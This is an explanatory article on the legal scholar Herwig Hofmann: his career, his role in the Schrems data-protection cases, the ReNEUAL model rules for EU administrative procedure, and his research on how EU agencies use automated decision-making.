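# Herwig C. H. Hofmann: career, works and the path to automated decision-making in EU public law

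## Who is Herwig Hofmann, and what has Hofmann done as a teacher, adviser and litigator?

Herwig C. H. Hofmann is a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, where he is Professor of European and Transnational Public Law. He specialises in EU administrative law, which governs how EU bodies, and national authorities applying EU law, prepare, take and answer for decisions. He co-wrote one of the main textbooks in the field and helps to coordinate a network of scholars who drafted a model code of administrative procedure for the EU. He has also appeared before the EU's highest court in the cases arising from the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems's complaints about Facebook.

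Hofmann's writing since about 2021 on automated decision-making, the use of software to support or replace human steps in a decision, is the most relevant part of his work for readers concerned with AI in government. The University of Luxembourg lists a 2024 book on the subject among his key publications. Hofmann came to the subject as a public lawyer. He had worked on questions of who may decide, on what legal basis, and where a person can complain afterwards, and had argued them in court, well before he applied them to software.

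### Education and posts

Hofmann holds an M.Jur., a postgraduate law degree, from Oxford and a doctorate from Hamburg. He completed his doctoral thesis in 1998, and the Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published it as *Normenhierarchien im europäischen Gemeinschaftsrecht* (2000), or "Hierarchies of norms in European Community law". The German National Library catalogues the book under legal norms and their ranking, typology and reform. Ranking was a problem at the time because Community law used the label "regulation" both for major legislation and for the detailed measures that the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted to implement it, so readers could not tell an act's rank from its name.

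Hofmann then became a full-time lecturer at Trinity College Dublin and, in 2004, the University of Luxembourg's first professor of law. He founded its Centre for European Law in 2006 and led the law research unit from 2006 to 2011. In 2012 the European Commission awarded him a Jean Monnet Chair, a title it gives to professors of European studies. He held it until 2015, according to *Herwig Hofmann*, a speaker's biography from Stanford Law School. He also founded Luxembourg's Robert Schuman Institute for European Affairs, which ran from 2015 to 2021. He became head of the Department of Law in 2020, and the university still listed him in that post in June 2026.

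Hofmann teaches EU public law and European and international trade and regulatory law. He has run the university's PhD school and headed DILLAN, a doctoral unit on law and digitalisation with funding for 17 PhDs. He has held visiting positions at Sciences Po in Paris, the European University Institute in Florence, Columbia Law School in New York, the University of San Francisco and Chuo University in Tokyo.

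### Who carries out EU law, and what the Charter protects

The EU makes far more law than its own staff could apply, so national authorities apply most of it, while the Commission and the EU's specialised agencies take some decisions themselves. The two levels also work together. Galetta (2019), in *Le Projet ReNEUAL*, calls the EU's administration composite by nature, noting that authorities must assist one another and that they exchange information through linked databases. Lawyers call a procedure composite when EU and national authorities each contribute steps to one decision.

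This causes trouble in data protection, for example. Under the directive in force until 2018, an independent authority in each member state supervised the handling of personal data there. Companies could in principle send data to a country outside the EU only if that country offered an "adequate" level of protection, and the Commission could certify by a decision that it did. Someone in Ireland who objected to such a transfer would complain to the Irish authority, but the outcome might depend on the Commission's decision, which neither the Irish authority nor an Irish court could strike down.

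Only the Court of Justice, the EU's court in Luxembourg, can declare an EU act invalid. Cases like these reach it when a national court hearing a dispute asks for a preliminary ruling on the meaning or validity of EU law. The Court of Justice answers the questions, and the national court then decides the dispute in line with the answer, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

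The yardstick for validity is often the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Three of its articles recur throughout Hofmann's work:

- Article 41, on good administration, entitles people to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It includes the right to a hearing before an unfavourable decision, access to one's file, and reasons. In Galetta's account, it brought together procedural rights that had been scattered and gave them constitutional rank.
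- Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law have suffered a violation.
- Article 52(1) governs limits on Charter rights. The law must provide for the limit, the limit must leave the essence of the right intact, and it must be proportionate, meaning necessary for a legitimate aim.

A court normally weighs an interference with a right against the public interest behind it. Under Article 52(1), however, a measure that reaches the "essence" of the right is unlawful whatever the public interest.

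### The Schrems cases

In 2013 Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner about the transfer of European users' data by Facebook's Irish subsidiary to servers in the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Schrems argued that American law and practice did not protect the data against this surveillance. The Irish authority rejected the complaint, mainly because the European Commission had found in 2000 that protection in the US was adequate under "Safe Harbour", a set of privacy principles that American companies could choose to join. Schrems challenged the rejection in the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented a national authority from investigating.

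On 6 October 2015, in the case now known as Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national authority must examine such a complaint with complete independence, whatever the Commission has found. If the authority or the complainant thinks the Commission's decision is invalid, each must be able to go to a national court, which can then refer the matter to the Court of Justice. The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), sets out the reasoning.

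The judges also struck down the Safe Harbour Decision. The Commission should have established that the US ensured protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, but it had examined only the Safe Harbour scheme. The scheme bound the companies that joined it but not American public authorities, and companies had to disregard its principles where they conflicted with US national security requirements. The judges added that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. They also found that a law compromises the essence of the right to judicial protection if people cannot go to court to see, correct or erase their data. The Irish authority then had to examine the complaint after all.

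Hofmann was one of four lawyers who represented Schrems in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judgment lists him as "Rechtsanwalt", the German title for a practising lawyer, alongside two Irish barristers and a solicitor. He soon wrote about the case in *The Global Reach of EU Fundamental Rights* (2015), a guest editorial for the Italian Journal of Public Law, and disclosed in a footnote that he had represented Schrems.

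The editorial's main claim is that this was the first time the Court had invalidated an act of the EU institutions for violating the untouchable core of a fundamental right. Hofmann thought the extension of that finding to Article 47 especially important for holding administrations to account, because the Safe Harbour Decision had left people with no independent review once American secret services processed their data. He also discussed the duty of care, which requires an authority to examine all relevant facts fully and impartially before it decides. On Hofmann's reading, the judgment applied this duty to both the Commission and the national authorities, and also required the Commission to revisit its own decisions regularly, especially when it had reason to believe that conditions had changed.

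The editorial is counsel's reading of a case his side had won, and it mainly emphasises the essence of rights. The Court's own summary also gives other grounds for invalidity, namely that the Commission had never made the finding the directive required and had no competence to restrict the powers of national authorities. Hofmann also criticised the judgment, noting that the Court required national authorities to be able to bring proceedings before a national court but did not explain how they should do so. He added that the laws of many EU countries do not meet the standard of protection that the judgment set for non-EU countries.

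The second case went less well. In 2014 Schrems had sued Facebook Ireland in Vienna over alleged breaches of data protection law, both for himself and for other users who had assigned him their claims. More than 25,000 people had done so, but the action covered only seven of them. EU rules on jurisdiction let consumers sue a foreign company in their home courts. Facebook argued that Schrems's books, lectures and fundraising had made him a professional, and that in any case consumers could not transfer the right to sue at home to someone else.

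The Austrian Supreme Court referred both points to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and each side won one. The Court's *Mr Schrems may bring an individual action in Austria against Facebook Ireland* (2018) explains that users of a private account do not lose consumer status through campaigning or expertise. But consumers can sue in their home court only if they are personally a party to the contract, so Schrems could not bring the assigned claims there. This was a defeat for the idea of a Europe-wide collective action in one consumer's home court. The Court's judgment, *Maximilian Schrems v Facebook Ireland Limited*, lists Hofmann and W. Proksch as Schrems's lawyers. The day after the hearing in July 2017, the Max Planck Institute Luxembourg's *Workshop with Max Schrems, Professor Hess, Professor Hoffman and Mr Proksch* (2017) reported that Schrems and his lawyers had come to discuss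 the case with its researchers.

Schrems II continued the Irish dispute. Facebook now relied on standard contractual clauses to justify its transfers. These are model terms, approved by the Commission, in which the sender and recipient of data promise to protect it. The Irish authority asked Schrems to reformulate his complaint, concluded that the outcome depended on whether the clauses were valid, and took Facebook and Schrems to the High Court so that it could refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Meanwhile, the Commission had replaced Safe Harbour with another adequacy decision, the Privacy Shield.

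On 16 July 2020 the judges upheld the clauses and struck down the Privacy Shield. They found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the people affected had no rights they could enforce in court against US authorities (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). The Privacy Shield had created an Ombudsperson to receive complaints, but no rules secured the Ombudsperson's independence or gave them power to bind the intelligence services. The clauses survived because they oblige the sender to stop the transfer when the recipient cannot honour them. If the sender does not stop, and no valid adequacy decision covers the transfer, the national authority must suspend or prohibit it.

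Upholding the clauses was not a defeat for Schrems, who wanted the Irish authority to use the power it already had. Only the authority had wanted the clauses struck down, as his privacy organisation, noyb, pointed out in *Advocate General in support of "targeted solution" in EU-US data transfer case* (2019), its reaction to the preliminary opinion in the case.

The day after the ruling, Hofmann's employer, the University of Luxembourg, reported in *Uni.lu Law professor develops winning arguments in CJEU Schrems II* (2020) that the judges in both data-transfer cases had sided with arguments he put forward for Schrems. noyb describes his role more modestly: Irish lawyers represented Schrems, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union assisted as an expert witness on US surveillance, and Hofmann supported the case on European law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment,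 *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), lists Hofmann first among Schrems's five lawyers. It seems safe to say that he was the team's specialist in EU law, but the lists of counsel do not show who devised which argument.

CPDP's *Herwig Hofmann*, a biography from a conference on privacy and data protection, lists these three among his high-profile cases before the Court. Hofmann has also written commentaries on Article 47, and he told the university's news service in 2020 that his court work informed his teaching and INDIGO, a research project on information in the EU's digital administration.

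### Advice to governments

The University of Luxembourg reports that Hofmann has advised the governments of Luxembourg, Germany and France. The only example it describes is his advice to the French prime minister's legislative service on the 2015 code on relations between the public and the administration.

France's code of administrative procedure came into force on 1 January 2016, after attempts at codification failed in 1996 and 2004. It covers the dealings of public bodies with any private person, French or foreign. It deals with how an authority handles a request, when it must let people comment before it decides, when it must give reasons, and how people can get access to documents or contest a decision. In *Les relations entre l'Etat et les citoyens au miroir du droit administratif*, Michel (2017), a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, describes the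 code as mostly a restatement of existing law, with some simplification of difficult areas such as the withdrawal of unlawful decisions. Michel recalls that the drafters consulted an unusually wide circle of academics, lawyers and practitioners through an online forum. Hofmann was presumably one of the many people consulted, but the university does not specify what he advised.

The EU has no general code of this kind. Hofmann has worked on that gap for much of his career, and the European Parliament commissioned him to support the drafting of its 2016 proposal for such a law.

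## What do the textbook and the ReNEUAL model rules say about how the EU should administer?

Hofmann wrote a textbook on the EU's existing administrative law with Gerard Rowe of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder) and Alexander Türk of King's College London. He also worked with a much larger group of scholars to draft an administrative code, which the EU lacks.

### The textbook and the composite procedure

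In their 2011 textbook *Administrative Law and Policy of the European Union* (Oxford University Press), Hofmann, Rowe and Türk argue that no single perspective gives a full understanding of EU administration, and they combine three. The functional perspective covers the tasks of administration, whoever carries them out. The organisational perspective covers the institutions and other bodies that do the work, and the procedural perspective covers the processes that connect them. The three often coincide in a national ministry, because one body has the task, does the work and signs the decision, whereas in the EU different bodies often do these things.

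The book also explains why this body of law grew. The EU began as six states concerned with economic integration and now affects almost every use of public power. Over the same decades, governments everywhere did more to regulate risks in areas such as banking and food production. They also increasingly left services such as energy and telecommunications to private firms, which then needed regulators.

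The textbook has 181 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, only ten of them self-citations. A second edition does not seem to have come out yet. The University of Luxembourg's repository lists it as "in press" in a record that dates from January 2019. Hofmann's university profile describes it as forthcoming "this year" and gives the title as "Administrative Law and Politics".

Hofmann had already written about how administrations merge in "Mapping the European Administrative Space", a 2008 article in the journal *West European Politics*. The "space" is the area in which EU and national authorities, though organised separately, exercise the EU's powers together. *Digital Administration*, a later paper by Hofmann, Mir and Schneider that revisits the Model Rules, cites the article on how this cooperation evolved. At first, authorities helped one another on request; now, in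 many fields, they share information through common systems.

The legal form of this cooperation is the composite procedure, and state aid is an example. If the Commission decides that a government's subsidy to a company breaks EU law, it addresses the decision to the government and orders it to recover the money. A national authority must then demand repayment from the company.

The company now faces two decisions and two court systems. A national court can review the demand for repayment, but it cannot strike down the Commission's finding. Waiting for the national demand is also risky, because the Court of Justice has held that a company which clearly could have challenged the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but missed the deadline, cannot attack it later in a national court. The company's position is harder still when the step that mattered was a recommendation or a database entry,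 which a court might not treat as a decision. Craig, Curtin and colleagues (2014), in *ReNEUAL Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedure*, warn that people's rights can fall into a "black hole" between the EU's system of review and those of the member states.

Hofmann's other books include *EU Administrative Governance* (2006), *State Aid Law of the European Union* (2016) and the *Oxford Handbook of Comparative Administrative Law* (2021). *Specialized Administrative Law of the European Union* (2018), edited with Rowe and Türk, is the most relevant to the question of a code. It compares the rules in more than twenty policy sectors and shows where they duplicate one another and a general system might work better.

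### How ReNEUAL drafted its code

Hofmann and Jens-Peter Schneider, a professor of public law at Freiburg, started the Research Network on EU Administrative Law (ReNEUAL) in 2009. They coordinated it with Jacques Ziller of the University of Pavia, and it grew to well over a hundred scholars and practitioners.

The network set up four working groups, on rule-making, individual decisions, public contracts and information. The groups compared EU policy fields such as state aid, telecommunications and environmental protection with one another and with national law, looking for shared problems and good solutions. They then drafted rules, explained their choices in writing, and had judges, officials and other academics criticise the drafts over several rounds. Hofmann co-chaired the group on rule-making with Deirdre Curtin and Joana Mendes, and the group on information with Schneider and Diana-Urania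 Galetta. He was not on the teams that drafted the books on individual decisions and contracts, so these are less directly his work.

The drafters call their method "innovative codification". They gathered principles scattered across statutes and judgments, and changed them or added new ones where they found contradictions or gaps. This is more ambitious than the French code of 2015, which mostly restated existing law.

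ReNEUAL put the Model Rules online in September 2014. Translation exposed unclear passages, which the network corrected in 2015. Oxford University Press published the English edition in 2017, edited by Paul Craig, Hofmann, Schneider and Ziller. The European Law Institute, a body of academics and practitioners that works on law reform, had joined the project in 2012, when the drafting was too far along for the institute to review every provision under its own procedures. The rules therefore never became one of its formal instruments.

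### The six books

The Model Rules have the form of an EU regulation, ready for adoption, but they are a scholars' draft and bind nobody. If the EU enacted them, they would work as follows:

| Book | What it regulates | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| I | Scope, definitions and the relation to other laws | Sets the scope for the other books |
| II | Rule-making by the executive | EU authorities |
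| III | Decisions in single cases | EU authorities, and national ones where another law says so |
| IV | Contracts made by EU authorities | EU authorities |
| V | Requests for help between authorities | EU and national authorities |
| VI | Exchange of information and shared databases | EU and national authorities |

Book I provides that the code applies by default where no specific procedural rules exist, and that it helps to fill gaps in existing rules and interpret them. The drafters did not specify what should happen when an authority breaks the rules. Many national codes also leave this to the courts, and Craig and colleagues thought the EU courts had handled it well so far.

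### Rule-making

Much EU law comes from the executive. The Parliament and the Council of member-state governments pass a law and leave the Commission to fill in the details. Agencies such as the European Banking Authority often draft these detailed rules, which the Commission then adopts.

Book II would give this process a fixed order. An authority planning a rule must first publish a draft title, the rule's objective and legal basis, and the name of the body drafting it. Article II-3 then requires three things of that body:

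- It must examine the relevant aspects carefully and impartially.
- It must assess the rule's likely effects on society and the economy, and on fundamental rights and other values that EU law protects, such as the environment. It may include a cost-benefit analysis.
- It must write a memorandum that contains this impact assessment, explains its choices and discusses the alternatives. If it has heard experts or interest groups, it must name them and publish their supporting documents.

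The draft then goes online for at least twelve weeks, and anyone may comment in any official EU language. Afterwards the drafting body must report whether and how it took the comments into account, in enough detail for a court to review its reasoning. In urgent cases an authority may adopt a rule at once, but it must start consulting within four weeks, and the rule lapses within eighteen months.

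The first duty in Article II-3 is the duty of care, which courts had mostly applied to individual decisions and which ReNEUAL's *Book II* (2014) extends to general rules. The second is to assess the impact of proposed rules. It is meant to address the fact that proposed laws go through public debate in the Parliament and scrutiny in the Council, while executive rules may get neither. The Commission had already committed itself to assessing the impact of executive rules, but *Book II* cites some cases in which it published a full assessment and others in which it published none. Hofmann later returned to impact assessments in his work on automated systems.

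Book II does not cover guidelines and other informal rules, although authorities sometimes use these in place of binding ones. Its drafters acknowledge this large gap. They thought informality might help citizens by making such rules easier to change, and they merely hoped that authorities would follow Book II voluntarily. An authority could therefore avoid a twelve-week consultation by issuing a guideline.

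### Decisions in single cases

Book III covers a decision from the first application or investigation to its possible withdrawal. The authority must name an official responsible for the case. It must investigate impartially and consider facts that favour the person concerned. Before it takes an unfavourable decision, it must show the person the file, explain the main issues and the core of its reasoning, and allow enough time for a reply. The decision must give reasons and state how and by when the person can challenge it. If no other law sets a deadline, the authority has three months to decide.

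Most of this elaborates on Article 41 of the Charter. The rules on composite procedures in Article III-24 go further. If an EU authority makes a recommendation that legally binds the authority taking the final decision, the EU authority must give the person concerned a hearing. A hearing held only by the final authority would come too late, since that authority can no longer change the outcome. If an EU authority relies on a recommendation from another body that offered no hearing, the person must be told what the recommendation says and have a chance to contest its findings.

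This deals with part of the "black hole", but Book III binds national authorities only where a sector-specific EU law, or their own national law, extends it to them. Otherwise they follow national procedure, which must already respect the EU's general principles on fair hearings. The drafters knew that national authorities take a great many of the decisions under EU law, but thought binding them in general would be too difficult, technically and politically.

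### Shared information

Books V and VI do bind national authorities, because regulating only one side of an exchange would make little sense. Book V deals with requests for help. An authority must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and in principle it may use the information it receives only for that purpose. Book VI covers information that authorities provide without a request, through alerts and shared databases.

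Suppose a food authority in one country enters a mistaken warning about a producer's cheese in a shared alert system, and an authority in a second country takes the cheese off the shelves. The *ReNEUAL Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedure*, edited by Hofmann, Schneider and colleagues (2015), would give the producer several protections.

Before the system starts, a binding legal act must state the system's purpose, which authorities are responsible and who supervises them. Each entry must have a tag that records who supplied the data, who has looked at it, what they used it for and on what legal basis, so the producer can trace the mistake. The second authority must make its own assessment before acting on the warning, and must contact the first authority if it has doubts.

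The producer can ask the first authority to correct the entry, or go to the supervisory authority, which can also change or delete it. If nobody can establish who is right, the producer can have the entry marked as disputed.

Under Article VI-40, the producer can claim compensation either from the authority that caused the damage or from the authority in its own country. If the home authority pays without having been at fault, it can generally recover the money from the authority at fault. The authorities, which know how their system works, therefore have to sort out who was responsible, and the producer does not have to sue abroad.

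The protections have exceptions. A pilot project may run for up to two years without a basis in a legal act. In exceptional cases defined by law, authorities may skip the independent assessment. The second exception could matter a good deal, since authorities have the least time to check a warning when it is urgent.

### The European Parliament's draft

The Parliament had started on its own project while ReNEUAL was still drafting. In 2011 it set up a sub-committee on administrative law, which heard Craig, Ziller and Oriol Mir, another member of ReNEUAL's steering committee. In January 2013 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on administrative procedure, because with few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Later in 2013 ReNEUAL's coordinators argued for such a law at a Commission conference on justice, in the paper *Contribution by the Research Network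 on EU Administrative Law (ReNEUAL) project* (Hofmann, Schneider and Ziller, 2014).

The drafters welcomed the Parliament's request but thought it too narrow because it covered only individual decisions by EU bodies, not rule-making, contracts, databases or composite procedures. The Parliament wanted a general code to set a minimum standard that no sector-specific law could fall below, but the Model Rules allow such laws to give less protection in justified cases, provided the legislator explains why.

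No proposal followed, and the Parliament decided to write the text itself. Galetta, Hofmann, Mir and Ziller prepared two studies for its legal affairs committee, on the general principles of EU administrative procedure and on the elements of a possible regulation. ReNEUAL lists both among its documents. On 9 June 2016 the Parliament adopted a resolution that contained a complete draft regulation "for an open, efficient and independent European Union administration" but was legally still a request to the Commission. The University of Luxembourg calls the draft the Parliament's first fully formulated legislative proposal of its own.

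The draft is close to Book III in content, covering the start of a procedure, investigation, hearings, access to the file, the giving of reasons and the withdrawal of decisions. It applies only to the EU's own administration and excludes the procedures by which the Commission makes delegated and implementing rules. It also has no equivalent of Book VI. The draft, which Hofmann helped to prepare, therefore largely omits the parts of the Model Rules on which he worked most closely.

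The Commission was not convinced that the benefits of a general law would outweigh its costs, and it did not take up the draft.

### The case against a general code

One objection is that the EU may lack the power to pass such a code. It can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the main possible legal basis is Article 298 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, EU bodies shall have the support of an "open, efficient and independent European administration", and the Parliament and the Council must adopt regulations to that end.

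On the narrowest reading, Article 298 concerns only the internal workings of EU bodies. The drafters reject this reading because another article already covers staff rules, so Article 298 would add almost nothing, and because they think it conflicts with the records of the convention that prepared the text in 2002 and 2003. A wider reading, which the Parliament relied on, covers how EU bodies treat the public. The widest reading takes "European administration" to include national authorities when they apply EU law. The drafters found both wider readings reasonable, and no court had settled the question when they wrote.

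The drafters seem to have a sound legal basis for Books II and III, which mostly bind EU bodies. The legal basis is weakest for Books V and VI, which do the most to address the "black hole", and the drafters call it "particularly delicate". They went ahead because they considered the need for these rules more pressing than the legal question.

Critics also worry that a general code might stop the law from developing, or force routine and controversial matters through the same procedure. The drafters answer that sector-specific laws can depart from the code, and that a successful experiment in one field can later be added to the code. Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, praised the rules for avoiding excessive detail.

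US agencies must also publish draft rules and invite comments, and some scholars blame the resulting lawsuits for making rule-making very slow. After discussing this with US colleagues, ReNEUAL's drafters concluded that the cause may lie more in American rules on who can sue, which differ considerably from the EU's. Limiting who can sue may keep procedures quick, but it also leaves few people able to enforce those procedures, and the drafters complain elsewhere that the EU's limits have held back the development of legal principles on rule-making.

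The Commission objected that the rules were unnecessary because the EU already has Article 41, a large body of case law and the Ombudsman's code of good administrative behaviour. The drafters reply that people cannot easily find out what their rights are. The EU's main regulation on competition procedure, for example, does not mention that communications between lawyer and client are confidential, although the Court of Justice protects them. An authority can also violate the right to a hearing even if the law it is applying does not require one.

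These examples show that the law is hard to find, and a good guide might solve much of that problem. The argument that model rules are needed is stronger for rule-making and shared databases, where existing rules are patchy or missing and few people can get a court to develop them.

In 2026 the EU still has no general code. Craig and colleagues foresaw this possibility and suggested that legislators could copy parts of the Model Rules into laws on particular subjects. Judges have also used the project. In 2021 ACA-Europe, an association of the Court of Justice and the member states' highest administrative courts, held a colloquium on the subject of Book VI. ACA-Europe's *27th colloquium in Leipzig on 31 May 2021* (2021) explains that the aim was to apply ReNEUAL's comparative method to national laws so that the courts could learn from one another, not to revise the Model Rules.

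## How did Hofmann come to study automated decision-making?

Book VI of the Model Rules covers databases in which one authority enters information and another reads it before making a decision. Hofmann's later work deals with software that automates part of the reading and sometimes part of the decision. He does not seem to have written about how he moved from one subject to the other. His University of Luxembourg profile says only that digitalisation and AI are a line of research "developed in recent years". His publications and grants show the order of events, and his remarks show how he connects the two subjects, but they do not establish what first prompted the move.

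### From shared databases to automation

In 1996 the German public lawyer Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann described EU administrative law as consisting largely of provisions on information, which settle what authorities must tell one another and what the recipient may do with the information. Hofmann calls this description apt in the opening chapter of *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), a book he edited with Felix Pflücke. He thinks it has become truer since 1996. Hofmann had already worked on automation for several years by 2024, so the remark is better evidence of how he sees the subject now than of how he came to it.

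In an earlier article, from 2014, Hofmann and Morgane Tidghi examined people's rights when networks of authorities apply EU law. They discussed tagging information so that its origin and use remain traceable, and ReNEUAL included such tagging in Book VI the same year. In *Digital Administration*, their paper on updating the Model Rules, Hofmann and colleagues cite this article and remark that the demand for traceability has since appeared in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The similarity does not show that the Commission took the idea from legal scholars.

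The databases also supplied data for automated systems. The Schengen Information System, for example, served border and police authorities in thirty European countries in 2021. In *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, Hofmann (2021) explains that automated systems need large amounts of data and that authorities need software to use databases this large.

He points to three developments that were increasing the supply of data. The EU was linking databases it had set up for different purposes, such as those on air passengers and on travel permits. EU and national authorities were sharing records or keeping copies of them. Companies, especially financial firms, had to report more data to their regulators.

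All this makes it harder to check whether the data behind a decision is correct and who is responsible for it. Copying data also carries its own risks. Hofmann mentions that a Commission visit in 2017 revealed that the United Kingdom had illegally copied Schengen data.

### Two grants in one week

In April 2020 Hofmann won two large grants within days of each other. One, from Luxembourg's National Research Fund, pays for the doctoral unit DILLAN. The University of Luxembourg (2020) announced it on 21 April together with a second doctoral grant. The two doctoral grants totalled €6 million over six years, for 27 PhD candidates.

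DILLAN began in November 2020 and has funding for 78 months, which takes it into 2027. The University of Luxembourg names Hofmann, Katerina Pantazatou and Mark Cole as DILLAN's directors. Its doctoral candidates and one postdoctoral researcher work with 17 professors, two of them computer scientists and the rest lawyers.

The other grant, for INDIGO ("Information in the EU's Digitalised Governance"), came through NORFACE, a partnership of national research funders, with a contribution from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. Hofmann led the project with Schneider at Freiburg, Mir at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, Päivi Leino-Sandberg at Helsinki and Franziska Boehm at Karlsruhe. The grant was worth over €1.4 million according to the University of Luxembourg's *INDIGO project to receive over €1.4m for digitisation research* (2020), and €1.5 million according to the University of Helsinki's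 *INformation in the EU's DIgitalised GOvernance (INDIGO)*. The University of Luxembourg's *Research project INDIGO* lists the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, among the funders, almost certainly by mistake for Spain's state research agency, which has the same initials.

ReNEUAL is a more plausible source of the INDIGO project than the pandemic. Hofmann, Schneider and Mir had all helped to run ReNEUAL, and a summary by the German research funder DFG, *Information in the EU's Digitalised Governance*, presents INDIGO's leader as ReNEUAL's originator and coordinator. Hofmann said when the grant was announced that the pandemic had shown how vital the digital environment had become to society, but the pandemic is unlikely to have prompted the project, since the proposal had already been through two rounds of selection by April 2020.

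INDIGO ran for about three years from autumn 2020. Its aim was to map how information technology was changing the way authorities make rules and decisions, and then to work out how the law could protect constitutional values under those conditions.

### The working paper of June 2021

Hofmann wrote his introduction to automated decision-making (ADM) for INDIGO's first scientific workshop, in June 2021. He counts software that only supports a human decision as ADM, so an official who signs every decision may still be using it. Systems that handle a case from start to finish were rare. He gave the example of a speed camera that detects a speeding car and posts the ticket to its owner. Authorities mostly used ADM earlier in a procedure, to choose which cases to look at or to investigate them.

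In much of the paper, Hofmann fits software into legal categories he already knew well. He describes public law as a cascade that runs from the constitution through legislation and executive rules to the individual decision. ADM software generally replaces or supplements the executive rules, because its design settles in advance how an authority will treat many cases. Book II covers executive rule-making, and his doctoral thesis was about the ranking of legal acts. Judging from the content of these texts, he seems to have approached software with a framework he had used for twenty years.

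The paper also discussed "cyber delegation", a term for handing public powers to automated systems. Hofmann credits the idea to a 2017 article by the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. His contribution was to test it against the limits EU law already places on delegating power.

### What EU bodies were using in 2021

The INDIGO researchers also needed to know what software the EU's own administration used. No published report covered this, so they asked officials, with Mir's group in Barcelona doing most of the work. After many requests, they interviewed four people between July and December 2021, one in the Commission's agriculture department and one at each of three agencies.

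The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of substances and products in the food chain, and its experts must review the scientific literature to do so. They used to sift thousands of papers by hand, and a review was often out of date by the time they finished. By 2021 EFSA routinely used a commercial program, DistillerSR, to screen titles and abstracts. The program normally cut several thousand papers to a few hundred and replaced one of the two experts a review usually required. EFSA also wanted to automate the extraction of data from the remaining papers, and even the assessment of their quality. A human expert still wrote the final opinion, but could not consider an important paper that the software had wrongly discarded.

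The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) registers about 135,000 trade marks and 100,000 designs a year. When the owner of an existing mark opposes a new one, officials must compare the goods and services each covers, and a single mark can cover up to two thousand. An EUIPO tool draws on thousands of the office's earlier decisions to suggest whether two items are similar, and supplies the reasons given in those decisions. Officials remain responsible for the result, which the parties can challenge before a board of appeal. EUIPO built its tools itself, under a programme with a budget of €2.86 million and the equivalent of 24.5 full-time staff.

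At eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and asylum databases, software matches travellers' faces and fingerprints with stored records. The agency had awarded a group of European companies a €302 million contract to build the biometric part of a new entry and exit register and a service for searching several databases at once. The contractors kept their training data from eu-LISA as a business secret, so the agency did not know whether the data contained the racial and gender biases that studies have often found in such systems. It could still test how well the finished product worked, and the law set maximum error rates and required at least monthly monitoring. The researchers were told that accuracy had risen tenfold since 2014 and exceeded that of the most experienced border officials.

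The researchers contrast this with ETIAS, a planned permit system for visitors who do not need a visa. They say ETIAS applies fixed rules set out in legislation and grants the permit automatically if no check produces a match. If there is a match, staff at the border agency Frontex verify it, and a national official decides the application and gives reasons. The researchers think such a system will often be preferable to an opaque one that learns from data. The contrast may not last, since a chapter in the 2024 book by Paulina Jo Pesch and Boehm discusses possible uses of machine learning in ETIAS.

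INDIGO's clearest finding was that nobody had an overview of these tools. No central EU service kept a record of them, and the Commission department that had drafted the AI Act proposal did not know about them. Some agencies shared information through an informal network, but the Commission was not part of it. In the United States, by contrast, a report for a federal agency had identified 157 uses of AI in the federal administration. The AI Act's planned public database was to list only "high-risk" systems, and the researchers wanted it to include every AI system that a public authority uses.

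They also found that EU bodies depended heavily on outsiders. Of the four, only EUIPO developed its own tools. In the American report, agencies had built 53% of the systems themselves. Four cases are too few for a fair comparison, but eu-LISA's position shows what an authority can lose when it buys a system.

The researchers thought the benefits were considerable, including faster risk assessments, more consistent trade mark decisions and stronger border control. They considered it "reprehensible" not to use machine translation. They based these judgements largely on what officials said about their own tools, and did not measure whether decisions had improved.

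All of this describes the situation in 2021, when EUIPO's programme was due to continue until June 2025 and eu-LISA's contractors were still building the shared search service. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what these agencies use in 2026. The 2024 book includes the same four cases in an annex to Mir's chapter.

### Revisiting the Model Rules

Hofmann, Mir and Schneider tested their earlier work against the case studies. They concluded that the Model Rules were still a sound basis but that several provisions needed additions.

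In Book III, on individual decisions, they favour a clause modelled on the German law of administrative procedure. It would require an authority that uses automated equipment to consider relevant facts that a person puts forward and that the system would not have looked into. For example, if a person raised an unusual circumstance that the form had no field for, the official would still have to consider it. They concede that the general duty to investigate already implies this, but think an explicit rule would draw attention to the problem.

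For Book II, on rule-making, the harder question is whether software can count as a rule. If it can, an authority might have to publish an impact assessment and consult for twelve weeks before changing a program. The authors suggest stating that Book II covers procedural rules that programmers will later turn into code. They also consider a threshold that would exempt minor automation from the procedure unless, for example, it affected fundamental rights. They leave open whether the code itself could ever be a legal text.

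They propose that Book VI set stricter data quality standards and explicitly require that databases can work together. They also want to explore whether its rules could prevent accountability gaps when authorities contract out the design of a system. They think rules on data that authorities obtain from private companies might fit better in sector-specific laws.

The authors are most cautious about the duty to give reasons. The existing rule would allow EUIPO's tool to offer its officials reasons from earlier cases. They think more specific rules for AI are appropriate, but worry that too much red tape would stifle European innovation and leave authorities dependent on foreign technology. They suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities can test a system under supervision and must correct unacceptable results.

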